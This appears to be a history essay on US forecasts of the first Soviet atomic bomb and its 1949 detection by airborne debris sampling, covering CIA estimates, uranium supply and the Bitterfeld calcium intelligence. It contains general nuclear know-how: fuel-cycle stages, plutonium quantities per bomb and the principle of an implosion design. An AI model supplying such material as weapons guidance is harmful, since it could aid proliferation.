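# US forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb and its detection by airborne radionuclide sampling in 1949

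## What a bomb programme needs and what it leaves behind

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in northeastern Kazakhstan. The Soviets called the device RDS-1, and American intelligence called the test Joe-1. It ended a four-year US monopoly. Five days before the test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date of a first Soviet bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces that date back through the agency's estimates to July 1948.

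The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test by sampling the air. On 3 September 1949, an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska carried a sheet of filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet. On the ground, a radiation counter registered 85 counts (detected radioactive decays) per minute from the paper, above the threshold for concern of 50. Doyle Northrup, the technical director of the office that ran the search, and his co-author Rock recall in *The Detection of Joe 1* (1966) that successive readings from Alaska that weekend pointed more and more clearly to fresh fission products, the remains of recently split atoms. The staff in Washington found this hard to believe. A classified chart left in the room after Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest date for the first Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

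US forecasters based their estimates of the Soviet bomb on the materials that a bomb programme consumes. Its detection in 1949 relied on different evidence, the radioactive debris that aircraft collected on filter paper after the explosion.

### Organisations and dates

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which wrote national intelligence estimates from 1946 to 1950, was responsible for forecasting. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, with members from the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, produced the 1949 estimates of the Soviet programme. AFOAT-1, a secret Air Force office, was responsible for detection. It hired a private company, Tracerlab, to do most of its radiochemistry (the separation and measurement of radioactive substances) and asked Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first American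 bombs, for an independent check.

The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the science of the Soviet programme, and Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, directed the rest. The programme began in February 1943 with about twenty physicists, according to the Nuclear Museum, and grew quickly only in 1945. Several of the later dates come from William Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on Joe-1 for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

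| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb; Soviet work speeds up | Nuclear Museum |
| 31 October 1946 | ORE makes its first estimate: a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 | Steury |
| September 1947 | General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army chief of staff, gives the Army Air Forces the task of detecting foreign atomic explosions | Burr |
| July 1948 | The CIA names mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable | Steury |
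| July 1949 | An interagency estimate keeps mid-1953 as the most probable date | Burr |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests RDS-1 | Burr |
| 3 September 1949 | An American weather plane collects radioactive debris | Northrup and Rock |
| 23 September 1949 | President Harry Truman announces the Soviet explosion | Burr |

### From ore to bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Whether a nucleus is suitable depends on the isotope. Isotopes are forms of a chemical element that behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ in weight because their nuclei hold different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus and releases two or more neutrons that go on to split other nuclei.

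A government that wants a bomb can build large, costly plants to concentrate the scarce uranium-235 found in natural uranium. It can instead put natural uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium.

The early stages of the plutonium route handle the most material, so they are the easiest for outsiders to notice, but they are also the furthest from a finished bomb. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, estimates the cost of a minimal programme. Each year the programme mines 55,000 tonnes of ore, extracts about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, reduces that to 85 tonnes of metal, passes the metal through a small reactor and recovers some 10 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.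 That is more than five million kilograms of ore for each kilogram of plutonium.

**Ore.** American analysts in the 1940s had prewar geological surveys and reports from mines the Soviet Union was working in Saxony and Czechoslovakia. R. Gordon Arneson, summarising the estimate of 1 July 1949 in a State Department note, put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons came from outside the country. That left 100 to 150 tons from the Soviet Union's own mines, whose output was by far the hardest to check.

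**Metal.** Information about this step leaked because the Soviet programme depended on German goods and staff to turn uranium compounds into pure metal. The process takes a strong reducing agent, and the programme used distilled calcium from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. A source inside the factory supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium that left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town 40 miles east of Moscow. The CIA already knew of Elektrostal from the German physicist Adolf Krebs. He had gone there for a job interview in 1946, returned to Berlin and promptly crossed to the Western zone, where he reported that German specialists were producing uranium in electric furnaces at Elektrostal. The specialists' letters home also helped, according to Steury, because several gave the same Moscow post-office box and one bore an Elektrostal postmark.

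**Reactor.** Natural uranium will not sustain a chain reaction by itself. It needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. The two materials that do this well enough are extremely pure graphite and heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron. Arneson reported "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. He had "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite, though he declined to rule out a graphite reactor. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* records that a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals made the plutonium for the first Soviet test. The evidence about heavy water was good, but it concerned a different route to plutonium from the one used for the bomb.

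A reactor also gives off heat, which Soviet planners feared would reveal its location. Oleg Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a letter that Kurchatov sent to Beria in November 1945 about the site of the plutonium plant. Kurchatov wrote that water in the cooling towers would reach about 80°C and that the steam would give the plant away, especially in winter. He wanted the plant beside Lake Kyzyltash, where it was later built, because the lake could take the heat without towers. Others had objected that enemy aircraft could use the lake as a landmark, but he replied that the district had many lakes of similar shape.

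By the 1990s, overhead infrared sensors could be expected to detect an above-ground plutonium reactor of 40 to 50 megawatts if it was away from heavy industry. Nobody had this kind of surveillance in the 1940s. The Soviet government banned all flights over its main nuclear sites, and no aircraft passed over the lakeside complex until Gary Powers flew his U-2 spy plane across it in 1960.

**Extraction.** Workers next dissolve the used fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. The fuel is so radioactive that they must do this by remote control behind heavy shielding, so the building is unusual. Dissolving the fuel also releases radioactive gases. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, measurements at an American plant suggested that one of these gases, krypton-85, might be detectable 10 kilometres or more away. That could help an inspector near the plant but would be of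 little use to an analyst in Washington. In 1949 the Americans had evidence of a completed plant with "the earmarks of a plutonium extraction plant". Arneson cautioned that his colleagues might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the United States had done during the war.

**Bomb.** The last step handles kilograms of material, while the first handled thousands of tonnes. In an implosion bomb, shaped charges of ordinary explosive surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it inward until a runaway chain reaction starts. A heavy shell between the explosive and the plutonium, called the tamper, holds the core together for an instant longer and reflects neutrons back into it. Trials of the explosives look much like conventional munitions work even up close, and no outside observers were close to the Soviet trials. The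 Soviet design centre at Sarov occupied 232 square kilometres behind double fences and did not appear on any map. Steury notes that by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that they no longer got anything useful from Soviet science.

### What an explosion releases

When a plutonium or uranium nucleus splits, it usually breaks into two smaller nuclei of unequal size. The sizes vary from one fission to the next, so a large number of fissions produces a mixture of isotopes of many elements, including barium, cerium and zirconium. Most of these isotopes, called fission products, are unstable and eventually decay into other isotopes, giving off radiation.

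No one can predict when a particular nucleus will decay, but large numbers of nuclei decay in a very predictable way. The half-life of an isotope is the time in which half of any quantity of it decays. Iodine-131, a common fission product, has a half-life of about eight days, so half of it remains after eight days, a quarter after sixteen and an eighth after twenty-four. Other fission products have half-lives of seconds, months or decades. Heat, pressure and chemical treatment have practically no effect on these decay rates.

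A mixture of fission products changes its make-up at a known rate, with the short-lived isotopes dying away first, so a laboratory can estimate its age by measuring the proportions of the isotopes. The Alaskan station kept measuring one piece of paper because the speed at which its radioactivity faded helped to distinguish fresh fission products from the natural radioactivity of the air.

Fission products do not by themselves prove a bomb test, because reactors make them too. In a reactor, however, they build up over weeks or months, and most stay in the fuel. A bomb creates all its fission products in about a millionth of a second, so they all have the same starting date. In *Report of Surveillance*, a memorandum on the Pacific samples dated 9 September 1949, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter (1949), listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, the only one that required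 a Soviet bomb; a volcano; gases drifting the long way round from the American plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State; and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant.

An explosion in the open air is different because it releases all its fission products at once. The fireball vaporises the entire device, including the tamper and any plutonium that failed to split. The hot gas rises, cools and condenses into fine particles, which high-altitude winds carry across frontiers. The government that fired the bomb cannot then recover the particles or keep foreign aircraft out of the air over the Pacific. Bukharin, writing about a state that concealed whole cities, describes such explosions as "physically impossible to contain or conceal".

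### Signatures of inputs and signatures of an event

A physical signature is a measurable trace that an activity leaves outside the control of the people who carry it out. The Office of Technology Assessment uses "signature" more loosely, to include leaders' speeches and a sudden absence of papers from scientific journals. A government can script speeches and censor journals, but it has less control, though still some, over physical traces. Kurchatov's reactor was bound to produce heat, but he could choose to discharge it into a lake.

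Some signatures come from a programme's inputs and facilities, such as ore trains, calcium shipments, heavy-water plants, warm lakes and gases from an extraction plant. They are useful for warning because they can appear years before there is a bomb, but they measure only part of a programme's capacity. To get from tons of ore to a date, an analyst also has to judge how much ore has escaped notice, which moderator the reactors use, how long the fuel stays in them, whether the extraction plant works, and how far the designers have got. A wrong guess about any of these moves the date, and the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the ore figures alone. Most of these signatures also have innocent explanations. The Office judged that only a few of the signs of a weapons programme point to it at all clearly.

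The signature of an event comes from the explosion itself. Debris from a bomb shows that somebody has built one that works, even if analysts do not know how much uranium the Soviet Union had or where its reactors stood. But the debris arrives too late to serve as a warning, and it does not establish how many more bombs are coming. Estimating that still requires information about ore, metal and reactors.

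Detecting a bomb programme from its debris also depends on whether the government tests, and where. By the 1990s, competent designers could have fielded a simple fission weapon with fair confidence without a nuclear test. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing above ground after a 1963 treaty, and Soviet engineers gradually became so good at containing the radioactive gas from underground tests that American debris analysis stopped working against them. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested in the open air. Burr notes that Stalin and his colleagues did not know the United States had a system for detecting such tests.

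## How the United States estimated the date of a Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

Americans were estimating the date of a Soviet bomb before they had tested their own. In 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime scientific research, and his colleague James Conant wrote an analysis of postwar atomic policy for the Secretary of War. They thought the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to OSTI, the technical information office of the US Department of Energy. Over the next four years, other well-placed people gave estimates ranging from two to twenty years. President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*.

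Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* quotes many of these forecasts from the original testimony, letters and articles. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) adds two that were current in April 1947. Each date in the fourth column of the table is the date of the forecast plus the interval it predicted.

| When | Who | Forecast | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
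| 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant | Three or four years | 1947 to 1948 | OSTI |
| 28 September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, to the War Department | Three years for the science and five "by major effort" for the industry, or seven to ten at a peacetime pace | 1950 to 1955 | Gordin |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves, to the House of Representatives | "From 5 to 20 years" | 1950 to 1965 | Gordin |
| 18 October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist, to the House | Perhaps six years | 1951 | Gordin |
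| 29 November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter" | 1960 to 1965 | Gordin |
| 10 December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | "Perhaps two years" | End of 1947 | Gordin |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | Five years | 1951 | Gordin |
| April 1947 | Naval Intelligence | 1952 at the earliest | 1952 | Friedman and colleagues |
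| April 1947 | Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer | A decade away | 1957 | Friedman and colleagues |
| April 1948 | Oppenheimer, in a letter | Not "for a long time to come" | None | Gordin |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | At least four years, and 1970 would be no surprise | 1952 to 1970 | Gordin |
| June 1948 | Groves, in the *Saturday Evening Post* | At least a decade from August 1945, even with the American blueprints | 1955 or later | Houghton |

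Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, gave three different ranges in nine weeks, but under different conditions. He told the House that the spread between five and twenty years depended on how "all-out" a country went and how far it "threw security to the winds". Before the Senate, he assumed complete secrecy and gave an estimate at the long end. He assumed that a government had to trade speed against secrecy, so none of his estimates covered a government that achieved both.

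The companies that had built the American plants supported Groves's low opinion of Soviet industry. On 21 May 1945 a DuPont official told him by telephone that the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". On 1 June four industrialists told the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists advising on atomic policy, how the Soviets would fare if they tried to copy the plants. Walter Carpenter of DuPont said they would need at least four or five years for a plutonium works like the one at Hanford, even if they started with the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that with captured German specialists they might have an electromagnetic plant, which separates uranium isotopes with magnets, in full operation after three years. James Rafferty of Union Carbide said they would need at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, in which uranium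 gas passes through millions of very fine barriers, including five years to invent the barrier. James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that the Soviets could make precise enough equipment at all.

Houghton writes that Groves grew more confident in his twenty-year estimate as each man testified, but the testimony seems to give little reason for this. A bomb programme needs only one source of plutonium or concentrated uranium-235, so the quickest plant matters far more than the slowest, and the industrialists had estimated three to five years for the quicker plants.

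Physicists mostly gave shorter times. Many had met the leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought them able to repeat the work. Bethe and Seitz settled on five years after considering the incentives, scientific talent, technology, starting point and uranium supply of several countries. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to forecast a later bomb, and that less informed people came closer to the actual date. Groves, for example, had secret information that his side controlled nearly all the world's known uranium. Bush and Conant do not fit this pattern, since few people knew more about the American project and they gave one of the shortest estimates.

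Gordin's other criticism, which is more damaging to the forecasts as a whole, is that the forecasters rarely specified what they were predicting. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the physics, running a reactor, exploding a device or holding a stockpile. These stages are years apart, so forecasters who agreed on "five years" could have been predicting different events.

### The official estimates

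In October 1946, ORE, the CIA's estimates office, first estimated when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, in one paragraph of ORE 3/1, a survey of Soviet weapons programmes. Regular estimates followed because Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, kept asking for them. Northrup and Rock recall that the CIA coordinated these estimates with the other agencies "more or less thoroughly".

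| Date | Who | Earliest date | Likely date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | ORE, in ORE 3/1 | 1950 | "At some time between 1950 and 1953" | Steury |
| 1 June 1947 | ORE | January 1950, the "absolute lower limit" | None given | Steury |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA, to Hickenlooper | "Almost certain" not before 1951 | "Doubtful" before 1953 | Steury |
| 6 July 1948 | CIA, to Truman | Mid-1950, "remotely possible" | Mid-1953, "most probable" | CIA |
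| 23 July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | None given | By January 1951 | Steury |
| 20 September 1948 | CIA, to the Secretary of Defense | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | Gordin |
| 1 July 1949 | Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only one method | Mid-1953 | Burr |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | Steury |
| 20 September 1949 | ORE | None given | Mid-1953 | Burr |

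ORE last repeated the estimate three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it. Burr (2009) attributes this to how little contact ORE's analysts had with scientific intelligence by then.

In July 1948 the British Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a date for the Soviet bomb that was two and a half years earlier than the CIA's most probable date, which had gone to Truman seventeen days before. The British date was still sixteen months too late. Two British intelligence committees had also assessed what atomic weapons the Soviet Union might be able to produce by 1951, in a December 1946 report that History Commons catalogues. Steury notes that the British, too, reasoned mainly from a shortage of uranium, so they did not have a better kind of evidence.

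The American and British governments could not fully compare their reasoning either. Arneson explained in a 1949 State Department memorandum that they had worked together only on estimates of Soviet mining rates and ore stocks. The McMahon Act, the 1946 law that restricted the sharing of atomic secrets, covered the number of bombs a given amount of uranium would yield. Their agreement about ore therefore did not test either government's assumptions about the steps from ore to bomb.

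### Counting forward from the American project

ORE's atomic analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, with some help from secret sources. Soviet security soon made that impossible, so they relied on what they could judge from outside: industrial capacity, the supply of materials, and the size and location of plants. ORE 3/1 called any such estimate "at best educated guesswork" and said its own was based on current Soviet capabilities, the past performance of Soviet and captured German scientists, and American experience. In Steury's view, the analysts interpreted everything else in light of the American experience.

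The analysts first had to work out what stage the Soviets had reached, and they had only scraps of information, such as the whereabouts of German specialists. The physicist Adolf Krebs, back from his job interview at Elektrostal, reported that the chemist Max Vollmer was working on heavy water and that Gustav Hertz's group was separating isotopes at Sukhumi on the Black Sea. From this the analysts could tell which lines of work the Soviets had started, but almost nothing about how far any of them had progressed.

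The analysts then added the time the Americans had taken to get from the same stage to a first test. ORE's summary of 1 June 1947 is the clearest example. It judged that the Soviets had enough uranium metal for, at most, a very small pilot reactor like the one the Americans first ran on 2 December 1942. It then assumed "in the worst case" that the Soviets would proceed from there at the American pace. The first American test took place on 16 July 1945, two years and seven and a half months after that reactor first ran. Two years and seven months from 1 June 1947 is 1 January 1950, which matches ORE's "absolute lower limit" to the month.

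The American pace has held up well as a minimum, since, as Gordin points out, no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. ORE's worst case assumed fast Soviet progress but wrongly counted from the date of the report in June 1947, as though a pilot reactor could not already have been running for months. Counting back from the actual test on 29 August 1949 by the time the Americans took to get from a pilot reactor to a first test gives mid-January 1947. The Soviets had reached the pilot-reactor stage by then if they matched the American pace, and earlier if they were slower.

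Finally, analysts adjusted the estimate for shortages, which accounts for most of the gap between the earliest date and the most probable one. The interval from June 1947 to mid-1953 is about six years, more than twice the American one. Steury attributes the delay to the belief that the Soviets lacked good uranium ore and that Western export controls were leaving them short of equipment. In March 1948 CIA analysts judged that Soviet atomic plants were running near capacity because they lacked laboratory and experimental apparatus.

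The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum Hillenkoetter sent to Truman in July, contained another hint of delay. According to the memorandum, in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority", presumably Stalin, had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. This could equally mean that the programme was behind or that Stalin was about to push it harder.

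Analysts sometimes adjusted their estimates in the Soviets' favour. To estimate the Soviet stockpile for 1957, the 1949 committee assumed that Soviet operators would leave uranium in their reactors longer and so extract twice as much plutonium as the Americans had been. The Americans were only then adopting this practice themselves, after recalculating its risks. Arneson reasoned that a country short of uranium would be readier to take those risks. If the Soviets were not, he wrote, their maximum stockpile might be only half as large.

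The method was weak because it extrapolated from one success. By 1945 there had been two serious attempts at a bomb, the American one, which took about three and a half years, and the German one, which failed. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) says that many of the estimates rested solely on American and German experience, with no information from the Soviet Union. That is fair for much of the early guessing but too harsh for July 1949, when the committee had some Soviet information.

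### Heavy water, graphite and the July 1949 estimate

The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* is dated 1 July 1949, and Air Force intelligence attached it to its own paper on 13 July. In his covering memorandum, Arneson called it the first estimate in which "positive reliable intelligence" backed up what had been "educated guesses". He gave three findings that were relevant to the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb.

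The best-supported finding was that the Soviets had a large heavy-water programme. A heavy-water reactor cannot start without a large stock of heavy water, so the rate at which Soviet plants could produce it limited the rest of the programme. Arneson called it "the absolutely limiting factor". If the Soviets relied only on heavy-water reactors, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951.

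Graphite, the other practical moderator, would remove that limit, but the committee had heard no rumours of the Soviets making or buying any that was pure enough. A graphite programme would have been harder to detect than a heavy-water one. Heavy water has few other large-scale uses, so a plant that makes it in quantity strongly suggests a reactor programme. Industry routinely makes graphite for electrodes, and reactor-grade graphite differs only in its purity. The Soviets could have had a graphite programme without the Americans noticing any sign of it, so Arneson was right not to rule it out.

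The committee's third finding was the suspected plutonium extraction plant. The Soviet Union would presumably want such a plant only if it expected to have fuel to process. The plant therefore suggested that reactors might be further along than the heavy-water stock allowed, so some of them might use graphite. Arneson wrote that the earliest date of mid-1950 took the plant into account.

The committee's strongest evidence therefore pointed to mid-1951. It kept the earlier date because of a building it might have misread and the possibility that the Soviets were using a type of reactor for which it had no evidence. Caution also played a part. Arneson noted that military planners used these estimates, put a premium on "being safe", and therefore assumed the Soviets would solve their problems reasonably quickly. The caution about the reactor type was justified. According to the Wilson Center,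 Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

The Hanford reactors used graphite, and in 1942 the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who discovered plutonium, described heavy water in his journal as "the best second line of defense". An analyst who followed the American precedent closely would have expected the Soviets to build graphite reactors and develop heavy water as a backup. The precedent was a better guide than the direct evidence, which covered only heavy water.

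The new intelligence did not change the main dates, however. The CIA had already given mid-1950 and mid-1953 a year earlier, when, by Arneson's account, its estimates were still guesses. Arneson's reasoning about reactors concerns only the earliest date, and he offered no comparable argument for mid-1953.

The heavy-water case probably explains a discrepancy in the account by Northrup and Rock. They record that in July 1948 the CIA moved the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb to mid-1950, which was still the estimate in September 1949. But the briefing chart they remember from that month gave 1951. This is unlikely to be a slip of memory about a single figure, because they also write that the detection system was working in mid-1949, two years before the earliest date estimated for a Soviet test.

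The chart's mid-1951 date may have come from the July 1949 estimate, without the condition that the Soviets were using heavy water alone. It could also have come from the 1951 limit in the December 1947 report, but that report gave no most likely date, while the chart gave 1953. The chart also showed 1955, which the CIA had used in July 1948 when estimating the size of the Soviet stockpile, not the date of the first bomb.

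### "Earliest possible" and "most probable"

Neither the CIA nor the joint committee attached a probability to its dates. "Most probable" means the single most likely date, without specifying how likely that date or the years around it were. Someone who thought there was a one-in-three chance of a Soviet bomb before 1952 could have signed the July 1949 estimate, and so could someone who put the chance at one in fifty, although the two should have wanted very different defence budgets.

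Analysts calculated the "earliest possible" date by assuming that the Soviets would meet no serious delay after the stage they were believed to have reached. The date was a hard limit only if the analysts were right about that stage. In July 1948 the CIA weakened even this date by calling it "remotely possible", which encouraged readers to disregard it and plan for 1953.

The CIA also changed the event it was predicting. In July 1948 it estimated when the Soviet Union might have "completed" a first bomb. That September it gave the Secretary of Defense the same two dates for when the Soviets would have "exploded" one. Building a bomb and preparing a test site are separate jobs, so at least one of these statements should have had different dates.

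Readers have confused the lower limit with the best guess ever since. Houghton, for example, writes that the consensus had been that 1953 was "the earliest probable date", which combines the two.

Steury remarks that with analysis the projections became "more precise but less accurate". ORE's first range, 1950 to 1953, began four months after the actual test and favoured neither end. In December 1947 the CIA called a bomb before 1953 doubtful and said that "a probable date cannot be estimated". Seven months later it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. It also changed the earliest date from 1951 to mid-1950, while telling Truman that it had received no information requiring changes to the argument of the December report. It had learned only one thing about uranium, that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought. It therefore raised the number of bombs it expected by 1955, but did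 not change the most probable date for the first one.

One thing that had changed was the demand for an answer. The head of one service's intelligence branch had objected that the December report's optimistic finding would lull readers into a false sense of security and gave them no incentive to act. Northrup and Rock comment drily that intelligence staff had not yet established that providing incentives was not their job. It is unclear whether his objection had anything to do with the earlier lower limit in July.

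The CIA told Truman that the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence branches of the State, Army, Navy and Air Force departments had all concurred in its forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. Six months later, the agency reported that it lacked the information to reappraise the date. Gordin observes that "five years" tended to move along with the calendar, so that people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. The official forecast, by contrast, stayed at mid-1953 through the summer of 1949, when that was less than four years away, although nobody had confirmed that the Soviet programme was keeping to the slow schedule the date assumed.

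Having two dates later helped Hillenkoetter defend the CIA's forecast. On 17 October 1949 he told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the CIA had made an "error of a few months" and that he did not think it had been taken by surprise. He was measuring from mid-1950, ten months after the Soviet test. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, then read out the 1949 estimate, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, nearly four years too late. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

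## The uranium assumption and the calcium evidence against it

American analysts put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb as late as mid-1953, partly because they believed the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore. Measuring ore was reasonable because every route to a bomb begins with uranium, and analysts who could not get anyone into a Soviet laboratory could still read prewar geological surveys. Those surveys gave no sign of rich Soviet deposits. The American and British governments were also buying up the rich deposits elsewhere, so the analysts thought they knew what ore the Soviets had and what ore they could not get.

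Steury counts ore as high-grade if at least half of it is uranium, and says the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. A ton of uranium takes two tons of ore at 50 per cent and a hundred tons at 1 per cent. Poor ore requires far more labour, transport and chemical plant, but a country with enough of it can still get the uranium. In 1993, when extraction methods were better, the Office of Technology Assessment costed a minimal programme using ore that yielded less than 0.2 per cent of its weight in uranium oxide.

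### The Combined Development Trust

General Groves wanted to know where the world's uranium was before he tried to buy it. He launched a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project, whose staff went through tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries. The Combined Development Trust, which the American and British governments formed in June 1944 with Groves as chairman, bought the uranium. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves avoided congressional oversight by paying for the survey and the purchases from his personal bank account, to which the Manhattan Project transferred tens of millions of dollars.

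In 1945 the Trust persuaded the Belgian government to grant it the entire output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo. The Congo supplied about two-thirds of the 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide that the Manhattan Project had acquired by January 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. The Trust also pursued much smaller deposits. In December 1945 Groves reported that it was seeking complete control of Portugal's uranium, which was enough for a country to do "extensive experimental work", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*.

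Groves (1945) summarised the survey's findings in a letter to the chairman of the Combined Policy Committee, which supervised the Trust. The Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium, a figure that excludes unmined deposits. Groves also considered large low-grade deposits that countries might develop in ten years or more "if no consideration is given to costs". The Trust's group had only 35 per cent of those, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest.

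Groves thought the Soviets probably could not use their uranium deposits unless they disregarded costs completely. At the committee's meeting he said there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and according to the minutes the low-grade ore would need "a revolution in extraction technique". The low opinion of Soviet uranium therefore depended on a judgement about what the Soviets would pay as well as on geology. That judgement was doubtful, because a government that had put its security chief in charge of the bomb was unlikely to give up over the price of ore.

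Groves called his figures rough approximations and expected them to change. The analysts also had a specific reason to expect change, because Adolf Krebs, the physicist who returned from Elektrostal, had told them that a former director of the Czechoslovak uranium mines was prospecting near Tashkent. They knew the Soviets were looking for ore but had no direct evidence that the search had succeeded. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, later suggested that a deception programme had misled the Americans about Soviet ore. Steury rejects this and attributes the Americans' confidence to the prewar surveys.

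The Trust's own work did not stay secret either. Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington, was a Soviet agent, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says Stalin learned some of what the Trust and the survey were doing through espionage.

### From tons of ore to numbers of bombs

On 1 June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. Henry Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (1973), quotes these figures from their report. He was a scientist in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, which moved to the new central intelligence organisation early in 1947.

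Two years later the estimated stock was much larger. In his State Department note on the July 1949 estimate, Arneson gave 1,325 tons of oxide as the most probable figure and 2,150 tons as the maximum. He also broke down annual production by country, but gave no separate figures for Poland and Bulgaria or for the Soviet Union. Those two rows of the table were calculated by subtracting his other figures from his totals.

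| Where the ore came from | Tons of uranium oxide a year, July 1949 |
|---|---|
| Saxony | 250 to 400 |
| Czechoslovakia | 200 to 250 |
| Poland and Bulgaria | About 20 to 50 |
| Soviet Union | 100 to 150 |
| Total | 570 to 850 |

The committee expected most of this supply to run out, with Saxony exhausted in about a year and Czechoslovakia between 1955 and 1957, leaving the Soviets with a total of about 2,500 tons of uranium metal. That total roughly matches a calculation from the committee's lower figures. The 1,325 tons in stock, plus 570 tons for one more year with Saxony and 320 tons a year without it until mid-1956, come to about 3,800 tons of oxide. Some of that weight is oxygen, and some uranium is lost in processing. According to Lowenhaupt, the mid-1949 ore estimate implied a probable 850 tons of metal to date, or about 64 per cent of the weight of the oxide in stock. At the same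 ratio, 3,800 tons of oxide would yield a little over 2,400 tons of metal.

To estimate the number of bombs, the analysts had to multiply the tons of uranium by the plutonium expected from each ton, then divide by the plutonium in one bomb. Lowenhaupt gives 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton as a reasonable yield. At that rate, 2,500 tons of uranium would produce 500 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 50 to 100 bombs at ten kilograms each. The yield affects the number of bombs as much as the amount of ore does, so Arneson's maximum stockpile depended heavily on how long the Soviets left their fuel in the reactors.

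In July 1948, the CIA had told Truman that the Soviets would have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if they completed the first in 1953, and at most 50 if they completed it in 1950. Counting to the middle of 1955, that is 20 bombs in two years or 50 in five, which is ten a year in both cases. The analysts seem to have settled on an annual rate that the ore could support and multiplied it by the number of years left after the first bomb. If so, they had to assume a date for the first bomb before they could calculate the stockpile, and they could not use the ore estimate to choose that date.

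### Calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer came forward in Berlin and reported that the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had just started making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day. He said trucks took it to Berlin every afternoon in boxes labeled for Zaporozhe, a city on the Dnieper. He believed the calcium was a "slowing agent" for making atomic explosive.

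He was wrong about what the calcium was for, but Lowenhaupt's section recognised its use. Auergesellschaft, the Berlin company that made uranium for Germany's wartime atomic project, had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal. Nikolaus Riehl, a researcher there, had since gone to work for the Soviets with his whole team.

The section set out to learn how much calcium the Soviets wanted, how pure it had to be, where it was going and what other uses it might have. By mid-January 1947 it had confirmation from Bitterfeld that the requirement was 30 tons a month, twice the rate the engineer had reported. The Soviets also wanted the calcium distilled, which removes impurities by boiling the metal and condensing the vapour.

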